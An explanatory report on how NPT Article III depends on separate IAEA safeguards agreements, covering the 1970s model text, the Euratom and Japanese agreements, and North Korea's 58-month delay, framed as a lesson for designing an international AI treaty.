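# NPT Article III and the separate IAEA safeguards agreement, and whether an AI treaty would need the same two steps

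## How NPT Article III and the safeguards agreements fit together

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments signed it on 1 July 1968, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970. Liou, in *Legally bound*, counted 191 parties in 2022. Five of them (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) are nuclear-weapon states because each had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The other 186, the non-nuclear-weapon states, give up nuclear weapons under Article II but keep the right under Article IV to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

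The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from their reactors, laboratories and fuel plants to weapons. Its accounting, monitoring and inspection measures are called safeguards. The NPT obliges every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, but it does not give the inspectors any rights. Those rights come from a separate agreement between each state and the IAEA, which some states took years or decades to conclude. The drafters of any advanced AI treaty with an international evaluator will have to choose between copying this two-step arrangement and writing the evaluator's rights into the treaty.

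### The four paragraphs of Article III

In the text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the first paragraph of Article III commits each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" that it must still negotiate with the IAEA. The state thus promises to accept safeguards whose content the later agreement will supply.

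Paragraph 1 sets the purpose and scope of the safeguards agreement. Safeguards are only for verifying that the state keeps its NPT obligations. They cover all "source or special fissionable material" in all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Source material is roughly natural and depleted uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is roughly plutonium and enriched uranium. Paragraph 1 leaves it to the agreement to set how often inspectors may come, what notice they must give, which buildings they may enter and what papers the state must hand over.

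The word "peaceful" in Article III leaves a deliberate gap. The NPT forbids explosive uses of nuclear material but leaves other military uses open, because a number of states wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships (Rockwood 2013, *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*). A state may therefore take material out of safeguards for a submarine reactor, after agreeing with the IAEA on how long the material will be out and how its quantities will be reported.

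Paragraph 2 applies to every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states. A party may not supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce special fissionable material, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material is under the safeguards that Article III requires. This rule also covers exports to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. According to Rockwood, the IAEA does not verify whether suppliers obey it, though it receives some information on exports. A state that wants to import a reactor or its fuel therefore has a practical reason to conclude a safeguards agreement, which a state with no nuclear plans lacks.

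Paragraph 3 protects the states under inspection by requiring that safeguards not hamper their economic or technological development, or international trade in nuclear material for peaceful purposes.

Paragraph 4 sets the timetable. Non-nuclear-weapon states "shall conclude" their safeguards agreements either individually or together with other states. The original parties had to begin talks within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, by 1 September 1970. A state that ratifies or accedes after that date must begin talks by the day it deposits its instrument of ratification or accession. In both cases the agreement must be in force within eighteen months of the start of talks, so an original party that began on the last permitted day had until 1 March 1972.

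Under Article IX, the treaty takes effect for a state that joins late on the day that state deposits its instrument of ratification or accession. The ban on acquiring weapons therefore applies at once, but the safeguards agreement used to check compliance may lawfully take up to eighteen months to enter into force. Article III sets no consequence for missing a deadline. It provides no default agreement or provisional inspections, and it appoints nobody to rule on a delay.

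### Why the treaty alone gives inspectors nothing

The IAEA is older than the NPT and, as InDepthNews notes, is not a party to it. Its founding charter, the Statute, entered into force on 29 July 1957, almost eleven years before the first governments signed the NPT. Olli Heinonen, who once headed the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, writes that the IAEA "is not an NPT body" in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. He writes that the IAEA has the authority to decide only whether a state complies with its safeguards obligations, not whether it complies with all of its NPT obligations.

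The IAEA's Statute does not by itself subject a state to safeguards. Article III.A.5 authorises the IAEA to apply safeguards to projects that it assists, to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement whose parties request them, and to a state's own nuclear activities at that state's request. Article XII gives inspectors broad powers, including access at all times to relevant places, data and people. But these provisions are "not self-executing", in Rockwood's phrase. A country does not become subject to safeguards by joining the IAEA, and the IAEA can apply safeguards in countries that never joined. The IAEA needs the state's consent, which states most commonly give by concluding a safeguards agreement. Because governments have recognised that the IAEA can make treaties, each such agreement is itself a treaty between the state and the IAEA.

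A non-nuclear-weapon state therefore has two sets of obligations. It owes the other NPT parties a safeguards agreement, and once that agreement is in force, it owes the IAEA compliance with its terms. Diplomats distinguish between these obligations when drafting documents. The blog post *International safeguards at 2026 NPT* (2026) reproduces an early draft of the outcome document for the 2026 NPT Review Conference. The draft describes the IAEA as the authority that verifies compliance with the safeguards agreements that states conclude to fulfil Article III.1.

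### From accession to the first inspection

Norland is an imaginary state with one research reactor, no weapons programme and no earlier agreement with the IAEA. On 4 January 2027 it deposits its instrument of accession to the NPT. Article II binds Norland from that day, and its talks with the IAEA on a safeguards agreement must have begun by then. The IAEA does not yet have the right to see any documents or make any visits.

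The talks start when Norland requests them. The IAEA's Secretariat, the staff under the Director General, then drafts a text and sends it to Norland for comment. Little in the draft is negotiable, because the Secretariat works from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, which a committee of member states negotiated after the NPT entered into force. It sets the standard content of a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA), the type that covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. At this stage the IAEA may propose wording, explain it and remind Norland of the deadline. If Norland never requests talks, the procedure Rockwood describes has no step that lets the IAEA start them itself.

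Once both sides agree on a text, the Secretariat presents it to the Board of Governors, the body of member states that approves every safeguards agreement. Suppose the Board approves Norland's in September 2027 and authorises the Director General to sign it, which he does in October. The inspectors still have no authority under the agreement, because Norland's constitution requires parliament to vote on it first. Under INFCIRC/153, the agreement enters into force on the day the IAEA receives written notice that the state has met its domestic legal requirements. Rockwood adds that a state may choose entry into force on signature if its own law allows that. Norland's notice reaches Vienna on 10 March 2028, a little under four months before the NPT deadline of 4 July.

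The agreement enters into force on 10 March, which gives the IAEA its rights and sets several deadlines. Norland must send an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of that month, so the report is due by 30 April and must show the stock as of 31 March. The Director General proposes inspectors by name, and Norland may object to any of them. The two sides should settle the first designations by 9 April if possible; otherwise, the IAEA designates inspectors temporarily. By 8 June, 90 days after entry into force, they should also have agreed on the Subsidiary Arrangements, a confidential set of working rules for the country and for each facility. Norland provides the design of its reactor during those discussions, and inspectors may visit to compare the building with the drawings.

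Inspectors can begin checking the initial report before the working rules are complete. With at least a week's notice, they may go to any location where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. They may examine the records, measure the material themselves, obtain duplicates of samples and check that the instruments work. If they arrive in mid-May 2028, Norland will have been a party to the NPT for sixteen months without a visit or a missed deadline.

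### What the agreement grants

Most of the system is bookkeeping. A state under a CSA divides its facilities into material balance areas, zones for which its staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. For each zone and period, the IAEA calculates the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − stock at the physical count

In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero. In a plant that handles powders and solutions, measurement error almost always produces a nonzero figure, so the IAEA must also state the limits of accuracy. The aim under INFCIRC/153 is the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can no longer be ruled out. Heinonen puts it at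 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

To make the sum possible, the state reports changes in its stock within 30 days after the end of each month in which they occur, and sends a full balance within 30 days of each physical count. It must report without delay if it suspects a loss above an agreed limit. It must also supply design information on any new facility "as early as possible" before nuclear material goes in. In February 1992 the Board interpreted that phrase to mean from the moment the state decides to build.

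Inspections under a CSA come in three kinds, with different limits on where inspectors may go.

| | What the IAEA may check | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The initial report and changes since; material about to leave the state or just arrived | Any location where the initial report or a connected inspection indicates nuclear material, until the two sides agree on strategic points; for transfers, the location in the state's notification | One week; 24 hours for transfers |
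| Routine | Whether reports match records; location, identity, quantity and composition of the material; causes of discrepancies | Only the strategic points in the Subsidiary Arrangements, plus the records | 24 hours for facilities handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and for sealed stores of such material; one week elsewhere; some visits without notice |
| Special | A special report from the state, or a case where the state's information is not adequate for the IAEA to do its job | Additional information or locations, in agreement with the state | As promptly as possible after consultation |

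INFCIRC/153 also caps routine inspection, using a unit called the "effective kilogram" that weights material by its usefulness for weapons. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to at least 1%, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so ten kilograms at 90% count as 8.1 effective kilograms and ten kilograms at 4% count as 0.016. A facility with no more than five effective kilograms receives at most one routine inspection a year. A reactor with more than that may receive up to a sixth of a "man-year", or 50 inspector-days. Other plants above the threshold that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% have a yearly ceiling of 30 × √E inspector-days or 450, whichever is greater, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and yearly throughput in effective kilograms. A plant with E = 400 could receive up to 600 inspector-days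 a year. Because of the square root, the ceiling rises more slowly than E.

Special inspections are the exception to all these limits and, on paper, the strongest tool in the agreement, but they still depend on the state's co-operation. The IAEA must first consult the state and obtains the extra access "in agreement with" it. If they disagree, the dispute can go to arbitration, or the Board can declare an action by the state "essential and urgent" and call on the state to take it without delay, even during arbitration. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that the state has diverted no material, it may report the matter to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. INFCIRC/153 uses "may" here where the Statute uses "shall", and Heinonen takes this to mean reporting is in practice at the Board's discretion.

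A CSA covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, whether or not the state has declared it. But Kerr and Nikitin (2017) point out in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* that, under a CSA, the IAEA can in practice inspect and gather information only on what the government has declared. The Additional Protocol, a further voluntary agreement that the IAEA has offered since 1997, widens that access.

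### How long the agreement lasts

A CSA remains in force for as long as the state is a party to the NPT. Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Rockwood notes that CSAs contain no provision to keep safeguards, once a withdrawal takes effect, on the plutonium and other special fissionable material that the state produced while the agreement was in force.

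The IAEA began concluding item-specific safeguards agreements before the NPT. These cover only the facilities or material they list, and those concluded since 1974 keep safeguards in place until the IAEA ends them under its own rules. When a state concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA), it normally suspends any item-specific agreement it already has. The suspension lasts only while the CSA is in force, so the earlier safeguards should revive if the state leaves the NPT.

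A state that joins the NPT must still conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) separately, but leaving the NPT is enough to end that agreement.

### The five nuclear-weapon states

Article III.1 applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states, so it does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear-weapon members of the European Community objected to a treaty that would place safeguards only on non-nuclear-weapon states, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a page by the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. That objection led to the US voluntary offer agreement, which the US and the IAEA signed on 18 November 1977. Although the US had volunteered, the agreement did not enter into force until 9 December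 1980, three years later.

All five states have since made such offers. Under a voluntary offer agreement, the state lists facilities or material, and the IAEA may choose some, all or none of them to inspect. The state can withdraw an item by notifying the IAEA. Liou reports that the IAEA applies safeguards to large amounts of plutonium in the United Kingdom. The IAEA's yearly finding for these countries covers only the places it selected, not the rest of their nuclear programmes.

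### A party with no agreement

The NPT has no clause on what happens when a non-nuclear-weapon state misses the eighteen-month deadline for bringing its comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) into force. But Article III.4 obliges the state, towards the other parties, to meet that deadline, so a state that misses it is clearly in breach. The other parties may complain of the breach. The IAEA is not a party to the NPT and has no right under it to enforce the obligation.

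The second half is an inference, though a strong one. The Board's power to find that it cannot verify a state's material comes from the CSA, and here there is no CSA. Rockwood describes the penalties in the Statute as the response to a state's violation of its safeguards agreement. University of Duisburg-Essen's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* explains that no government body has agreed a definition of safeguards non-compliance. The IAEA's 2022 glossary, which has no legal force, equates it with a violation of the state's obligations under its safeguards agreement. On each of these accounts, if a state has never concluded a CSA, the Board has no agreement to find it in breach of, unless an old item-specific agreement applies. Practice is consistent with this inference, since all eight states in Heinonen's list of non-compliance cases before the Board, from Iraq to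 Syria, had comprehensive agreements in force.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state that violates its CSA also breaches the NPT. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) argues that the violation is not in itself a breach. It treats the duty in Article III.4 to conclude an agreement as the only legal link between the NPT and the IAEA, so a state that has concluded one has done what the treaty requires. That is hard to reconcile with Article III.1, which requires parties to accept safeguards and adds that the procedures "shall be followed". The dispute does not affect a state with no agreement, because even the narrowest reading of Article III requires it to conclude one.

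A state that concludes a CSA and then hides material risks being reported to the Security Council under an established procedure. A state that never concludes one faces only what the other parties choose to do, either at the review conferences every five years or through the Security Council on their own initiative. They have mostly just urged such states to conclude a CSA, as the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the Treaty did in a working paper for the 2026 Review Conference. A recent IAEA statement also records the Director General's call on the remaining states to act "without delay". According to the IAEA's results for 2024, carried by Energy Jobline (2025), three non-nuclear-weapon parties still had no CSA in force, and the IAEA could draw no safeguards conclusions for them. Two of the three, Guinea and Somalia, brought their agreements into force in 2026, and the European Union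 congratulated them.

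## The first agreements, 1970 to 1977: the model text and Euratom

When governments signed the NPT in 1968, nobody had yet written the inspection rules that Article III would oblige most of them to accept. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020) describes the NPT as a framework treaty whose details governments began to negotiate once it was in force. The rules came later because the drafters, after arguing for much of the 1960s about who would inspect Western Europe, secured a treaty by postponing most of that dispute.

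### Who would inspect Western Europe

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in the late 1950s. Its own inspectors checked the civil nuclear plants of its members. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT, the Euratom countries wanted to keep those inspections. The Soviet government objected that West Germany and its partners would then be inspecting themselves, and insisted on IAEA inspection. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts that left Article III blank.

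The text of Article III, left blank until January 1968, makes the IAEA responsible for verification, but Article III.4 lets states conclude their safeguards agreements jointly. The Euratom countries could therefore negotiate as a group, together with Euratom itself. How IAEA and Euratom inspectors would divide the work remained undecided.

Industrial countries also objected to the burden of inspection itself. Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative to the international organisations in Vienna, recalled these fears in *Safeguards*, a set of essays by five of the negotiators. The industrial states had expected safeguards to discriminate against countries without nuclear weapons, hampering their civil industries and their co-operation with other states, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would face no inspectors. They also worried about commercial secrets, since an inspector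 with free access to a fuel plant might learn how it worked.

Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the NPT in August 1968, and Italy and West Germany signed in 1969. According to *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, an account by the IAEA official Fischer, the five made it known that they would ratify only after concluding a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. Japan signed in February 1970 and also put off ratification. Signing alone did not oblige any of these states to accept inspection, so they could wait until the terms were settled.

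### The committee of 1970 and 1971

The Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee in April 1970 to advise it on what the agreements should contain. The Board wanted the committee to represent as many opinions as possible (Howlett, *The Negotiation of the IAEA-EURATOM NPT Safeguards Arrangements in Western Europe*, 1990). Any IAEA member could take part, so governments that had not joined the NPT helped write the rules for those that had. Nearly 50 states attended, according to the IAEA's *Ready for Negotiation* (1971). The committee held 82 meetings between June 1970 and 10 March 1971, with Kurt Waldheim of Austria, J. A. K. Quartey of Ghana and Bruno Straub of Hungary chairing in turn.

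According to Ungerer, delegations arrived wanting different things. States that had ratified and had little nuclear industry wanted a quick result, because the treaty's deadlines already bound them. Some others agreed, and would have been content to apply the IAEA's existing system. States with large nuclear programmes, which had signed but not ratified, wanted new rules fitted to the NPT. Those outside any regional group also insisted on the same treatment as the Euratom members. Governments that had not signed mainly wanted to avoid paying for the inspections, and some developing countries in the treaty sided with them.

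Much of the bargaining took place outside the Board room. Peter Kelly, a British delegate writing alongside Ungerer, recalled that delegates began settling disputes in the lounge and nearby restaurants. Another delegation once handed him a draft with "0810" in the corner, which he took to be the time its author finished it. The British worked to return a counter-draft the next morning marked "0635".

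Straub told the press in February 1971 that the committee had reached consensus on every difficult point without a vote. But France disagreed with the financing rules when the Board endorsed them on 20 April 1971, according to the IAEA's *Annual Report 1 July 1970-30 June 1971* (1971). Those rules kept safeguards in the IAEA's regular budget and limited what poorer members would have to contribute.

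According to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997), the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency did not release a detailed review of the negotiation until 1996, twelve years after the review was completed. The same source dates the Board's approval of the text to 1971. Rockwood gives 1972, but 1971 must be right, because the Board approved the first two agreements based on the text in June of that year.

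### What the industrial states won

The committee's text, INFCIRC/153, replaced the broad access in the IAEA's Statute with strategic points and caps on routine inspection. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, another contributor alongside Ungerer, wrote that this differed significantly from the IAEA's older rules. Many delegations had wanted more exact terms for how often inspectors would come and how long they would stay. Kratzer also explained that inspectors who see only the strategic points, where material is easiest to measure or watch, get in the way less and are less likely to learn something of commercial value.

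Several smaller provisions protect industry directly. A state may ask for a separate accounting zone around a process step that involves trade secrets. It gives the IAEA only the information that safeguards require, and the IAEA must keep commercial information confidential. The state reports an export after the companies have concluded the contract, and the IAEA may not delay the shipment. The state may withdraw its consent to a particular inspector at any time, though the text allows action against a state that repeatedly refuses proposed inspectors.

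Ungerer thought the rule on bookkeeping mattered politically as well as financially. Under it, each state runs its own system of accounts and controls, and the IAEA verifies what that system finds. The better the system, the fewer inspections the IAEA needs within the caps. This partly met the demand for equal treatment, because a country outside Euratom could offer a good national system where the Euratom members offered a regional one.

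Countries whose only nuclear activity was producing uranium or thorium minerals also benefited. The committee decided that safeguards would start later in the fuel cycle, when material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so routine inspections did not cover these countries' mines and ore.

The limits did not make inspection a formality. Kratzer stressed that the IAEA kept the right to check a state's figures with its own measurements, because a finding of no diversion had to rest on objective evidence, not on the word of the inspected party. The committee also rejected a proposal to confine inspection to the material a state had reported. The text instead refers to all nuclear material in peaceful activities, wording that governments relied on after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991.

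Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, who attended many of the meetings, wrote alongside Ungerer that delegates had sometimes agreed to wording without agreeing on what it meant. He blamed lack of time and the size of the negotiation, and he suspected that longer discussion would have changed the paragraphs on how often inspectors may visit. He wrote that a great deal had been left to the Subsidiary Arrangements, and that their handling could "easily change the outlook of the principles" in the text. A government unhappy with the standard agreement could therefore bargain again, in confidence, over the Subsidiary Arrangements.

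### Why one text served for everyone

The Board authorised the Director General to use the committee's text as the basis for every negotiation. If each state had bargained separately, governments would have wondered what terms their competitors had obtained, which would have revived the fear that had brought the industrial states into the talks. Imai's condition was "complete equality of treatment", and a common text came close to meeting it. It also suited small states, which had a deadline to meet and presumably few specialists who could draft nuclear accounting rules.

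The industrial states asked for limits on inspectors to protect their factories, and because the terms were uniform, the same limits applied to every other non-nuclear-weapon state, including those that later hid material. Nobody could offer West Germany light safeguards for commercial reasons and keep stricter ones for a country that gave more cause for suspicion.

Even with the standard text, the IAEA still faced long negotiations. *International Safeguards Updated* (Mahy, 1972), an American official's report on the following year, describes long hours spent on individual agreements and their working rules. To speed things up, the IAEA turned the committee's text into a full draft agreement, sent it to the states that had opened talks, and wrote a model for the Subsidiary Arrangements.

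### The first deadline

The NPT's original parties had to open talks by 1 September 1970 and bring their agreements into force by 1 March 1972. The committee had been at work for less than three months by the first deadline, so a government that began on time had no agreed text to negotiate from. The committee finished on 10 March 1971, less than a year before the agreements had to be in force.

The Board approved agreements with Finland and Austria in June 1971, when the IAEA was in talks with 29 states. Just under sixty non-nuclear-weapon states had joined early enough for the March 1972 deadline to apply, and nine met it. According to the IAEA's *Annual Report 1 July 1971-30 June 1972* (1972), Finland's agreement entered into force on 9 February, Canada's on 21 February, those of Bulgaria, Iraq, Ireland, Malaysia and New Zealand on 29 February, and those of Denmark and Norway on 1 March.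 Greece applied its agreement provisionally from 1 March.

Seven of the nine agreements took effect in the last two days, which suggests that the deadline put pressure on governments that were already close to finishing. Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary missed it by days or weeks. Austria was also late. The Board had approved its text alongside Finland's, but the agreement did not enter into force until 23 July 1972. Uruguay signed in September 1971 and had still not completed the process by the end of June 1972. In both cases the delay came after negotiations with the IAEA had ended.

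By 30 June 1972 the Board had approved agreements with 25 of the 68 non-nuclear-weapon parties. The IAEA's *The Spread of International Safeguards*, from about the same date, counts 31 more states in talks, but five of those were the Euratom countries that had not yet joined the treaty. On these figures, at least 17 parties had neither an approved agreement nor talks under way, although Article III.4 required all of them to have begun talks.

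According to the IAEA's annual report, the 25 agreements covered nearly all the parties that had significant nuclear activities or material, so most of the parties that were late had little to inspect. But this leaves out the countries that had not joined the treaty. The same report counts 21 nuclear power stations under IAEA safeguards, including one nuclear-powered ship, and only six of them were in countries with NPT agreements. Six others were Japanese and came under the older item-specific agreements.

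In 1975 the first NPT review conference called on parties without safeguards agreements to conclude them "as soon as possible", according to the text reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit. The Article III deadline for the original parties had passed more than three years earlier.

### The Euratom agreement

Euratom could not negotiate without the consent of all its members, including France, a nuclear-weapon state that had refused to sign the NPT. The French government argued that if the IAEA supervised Euratom's inspectors, and those inspectors visited French plants, France would come indirectly under the IAEA's influence. It asked for exemption from Euratom inspection before it would let the talks begin. Euratom's Council of Ministers authorized the talks on 20 September 1971, and they opened on 9 November, more than a year after the treaty's deadline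 for its original parties to start negotiating.

The two sides then moved quickly, agreeing a text in July 1972 after seven rounds of talks and signing it in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Seven states signed, including Denmark and Ireland, which had joined the European Community that January. Both already had their own agreements in force with the IAEA, which the joint agreement would replace. Its preamble, in *Acuerdo Salvaguarda*, a copy on the Spanish government's energy site, describes the seven as "signatories" of the NPT, and five of them had not yet ratified it.

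The agreement follows INFCIRC/153, with a protocol on how the two inspectorates work together. Euratom collects the plants' reports, checks them and passes them to the IAEA. The two bodies jointly examine the design of each plant and calculate in advance, by agreed rules, how many inspection days each will spend there. Fischer explains that INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to take account of how independent a state's control system is of the plant operators. An established international inspectorate such as Euratom rates well on independence, which lowers the IAEA's share of the inspection days. The calculation holds only while Euratom fulfils a list of specific undertakings.

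Sampling shows how the IAEA can use far fewer inspectors than a full check would need. In a plant that processes nuclear material in bulk, such as an enrichment or reprocessing plant, Euratom requires the operator to hand over a number of samples and measures them itself. The IAEA takes duplicates of some of them, which lets it test the operator's figures and Euratom's measurements at the same time. Fischer describes this as a "thin" layer of IAEA sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. He says it gives real assurance only if the IAEA can verify both sets of measurements and the samples are chosen purely at random.

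IAEA inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections, and they only observe when that is enough for them to do their job. The compromise gave the Soviet Union an outside check on West German plants and let the Euratom countries keep a role for their own inspectors. The 1968 treaty text had left room for roughly this settlement.

Ratification took another two years. The West German parliament approved the NPT in 1974, and the five countries deposited their ratifications on 2 May 1975, three days before the review conference opened. The joint agreement entered into force on 21 February 1977. Article III.4's eighteen-month deadline is hard to apply to this sequence. If the period began with the start of talks in November 1971, it ended in May 1973, two years before the five countries became parties. If it began with their ratification, it ended in November 1976, and the agreement entered into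 force about three months late.

### Japan

Japan waited for the Euratom terms and then asked for equivalent ones. It settled the main points with the IAEA in preliminary talks early in 1975, ratified the NPT in June 1976 and brought its agreement into force on 2 December 1977. That was less than a week before the eighteen-month deadline, counted from ratification. Under a protocol to the agreement, IAEA inspectors co-ordinate their work with Japan's national inspectorate much as they do with Euratom's.

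The dates show how the order of the steps differed between the early parties and the industrial states that held back.

| | Ratified the NPT | Settled the terms with the IAEA | Agreement in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | February 1969 | by June 1971 | 9 February 1972 |
| Austria | June 1969 | by June 1971 | 23 July 1972 |
| Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, West Germany | May 1975 | July 1972 | 21 February 1977 |
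| Japan | June 1976 | early 1975, in outline | 2 December 1977 |

Finland and Austria promised to accept inspection before its terms were settled, while Japan and the five Euratom countries promised only after they knew the terms.

### Ratification as a bargaining tool

The industrial states used the second agreement as leverage. The five Euratom countries announced in advance that their ratification depended on it, and Ungerer wrote that a failure in the committee would have hindered or prevented ratification in a number of countries. Ungerer had a stake in the outcome, but delegates from both superpowers also treated an acceptable inspection agreement as a way to enlarge the treaty. Kratzer, for the United States, expected many more ratifications to follow from the text, and I. P. Morokhov, the Soviet governor on the IAEA Board, hoped that it would bring in the states still outside.

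How much the leverage achieved is less clear, because some of the concessions had powerful supporters anyway. Kratzer noted that the United States had consistently backed the use of national accounting systems, and that the idea had already figured in the negotiation of Article III. Good terms also didn't bring quick ratification. The five took two years to ratify after signing their agreement, and Japan took five years after the Board approved the model text. This was partly due to domestic politics, including reluctance in Japan's governing party to renounce nuclear weapons for good. The terms were probably necessary for these countries to join, but clearly not sufficient.

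The delay did less damage than it might have because Euratom's inspectors were already working in the five countries and the IAEA was already inspecting Japanese reactors under item-specific agreements. A state with no earlier inspections that delayed its agreement for seven years would have gone uninspected throughout.

Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, said at the signing in Brussels that the Euratom agreement would bring more than half the nuclear power plants in countries without nuclear weapons under NPT safeguards. If the 1968 treaty text had contained the full inspection rules, governments would have had to settle the Euratom dispute before anyone could sign, and the NPT might have opened later or without West Germany. Because the safeguards agreement was separate, the treaty could start with the states that were ready, and the others could join later.

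Only some governments could bargain in this way. West Germany and Japan had industries that the nuclear powers badly wanted under inspection, and they had not yet ratified the treaty. A small state such as Lesotho, which had joined in May 1970, had neither advantage and accepted the text the others had negotiated.

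## North Korea: a treaty party from 1985, open to full inspection only from 1992

Japan and the five Euratom countries settled the terms of inspection before they ratified the NPT, but North Korea (officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) joined first and then withheld its safeguards agreement. It acceded on 12 December 1985, so its comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) was due to be in force by 12 June 1987. It signed one on 30 January 1992, and the agreement took effect on 10 April, 58 months late. By then it had started a reactor suited to making weapons plutonium, built most of a plant to extract the plutonium and, by its own later account, extracted some.

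### What the IAEA could inspect before 1992

Until April 1992 the IAEA had the right to inspect only the North Korean facilities covered by an item-specific agreement. That agreement, published by the IAEA as *The Text of the Agreement of 20 July 1977*, applied to a small Soviet-supplied research reactor at Yongbyon, the nuclear centre about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, it also covered a critical assembly, a laboratory device for studying chain reactions.

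Meanwhile, North Korea was building reactors on its own. One with an electrical output of 5 megawatts began operating at Yongbyon in 1986. It runs on natural uranium, and its used fuel is an ideal source of weapons plutonium. Each full load of fuel yields about 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about five warheads, according to Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), the first chapter of a history of the crisis. Work also began on two larger reactors. The smaller of them, with an electrical output of 50 megawatts, could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997).

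Chemists recover plutonium from used fuel by reprocessing it, and North Korea was also building a plant to do this, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The building was six storeys high and about as long as two football fields. The Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Nuclear Milestones* dates the start of work to 1985, while the IAEA's fact sheet dates it to about 1987.

None of these buildings was illegal in itself. The NPT lets a party reprocess fuel for peaceful purposes if the plutonium stays under safeguards. Froscher (2019) points out in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* that the reactor's fuel also corrodes in ordinary cooling ponds, so North Korea had to reprocess it sooner or later. But North Korea lacked the agreement that would have let inspectors check where the plutonium went.

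Without inspectors, outsiders depended on American satellites and intelligence. Froscher, a former CIA analyst, describes how North Korea's accession to the treaty affected the agency's judgement. In March 1986 the CIA took it as a sign of peaceful intent and expected inspections to bring better information. That October its analysts thought North Korea was unlikely to put a mainly military reactor at a known research centre or to agree to open one to safeguards. The CIA was giving North Korea credit for inspections that had not begun. By May 1988 it cited the missing safeguards agreement as a reason for "close scrutiny", but still reported no evidence of a weapons programme.

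### Two periods of eighteen months

North Korea joined the NPT because it hoped to buy Soviet nuclear power stations. The United States, which had been watching Yongbyon, had pressed the Soviet government to make accession a condition of the sale. Two weeks after North Korea joined, the Soviet Union agreed to sell it four stations. Article III.2 required safeguards on the reactors' fuel, so the sale gave North Korea a reason to finish its agreement with the IAEA. North Korea lost that reason when the sale later fell through.

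The IAEA apparently wasted the first eighteen months. According to a Brookings chapter, it sent North Korea the wrong form of agreement, and nobody noticed until the period was ending, when the North Koreans rejected the text as an infringement of their sovereignty. Froscher also reports that the IAEA sent the wrong documents, but he worked partly from published books, so the two accounts may share a source. Neither cites an IAEA record. The story is still credible, partly because the chapter also blames American officials for not reading the draft.

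The IAEA then allowed North Korea another eighteen months, until December 1988. History News Network's *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2006) notes that nobody objected. Article III.4 does not provide for an extension, so the agreement was overdue from June 1987.

The wrong form explains little of the later delay. By December 1988 North Korea had held the correct form for about a year and a half, and dozens of governments had already signed agreements based on the standard text.

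### What other governments could do

In November 1989 Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, asked his government to press for a visit to North Korea by Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, to find out why its safeguards agreement was so late. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of the British Parliament, the minister, William Waldegrave, refused, explaining that the IAEA was in direct contact with North Korea and that Britain did not recognise North Korea as a state. He then restated the deadlines in Article III, which had passed 29 months earlier.

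Flynn asked again in June 1990, this time about every NPT party with nuclear programmes outside IAEA safeguards. In Hansard (1990), Waldegrave named North Korea as the only party with significant nuclear facilities and no safeguards agreement. The only action he reported was that Britain, one of the NPT's three depositary governments, had made its concern clear at the IAEA.

North Korea drew more criticism at the 1990 review conference, and Fischer writes that its only response was to try to set political conditions. The United States had been working through the Soviet Union and China since 1989, with little effect. North Korea later said it had extracted its plutonium in 1990.

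### The price of a signature

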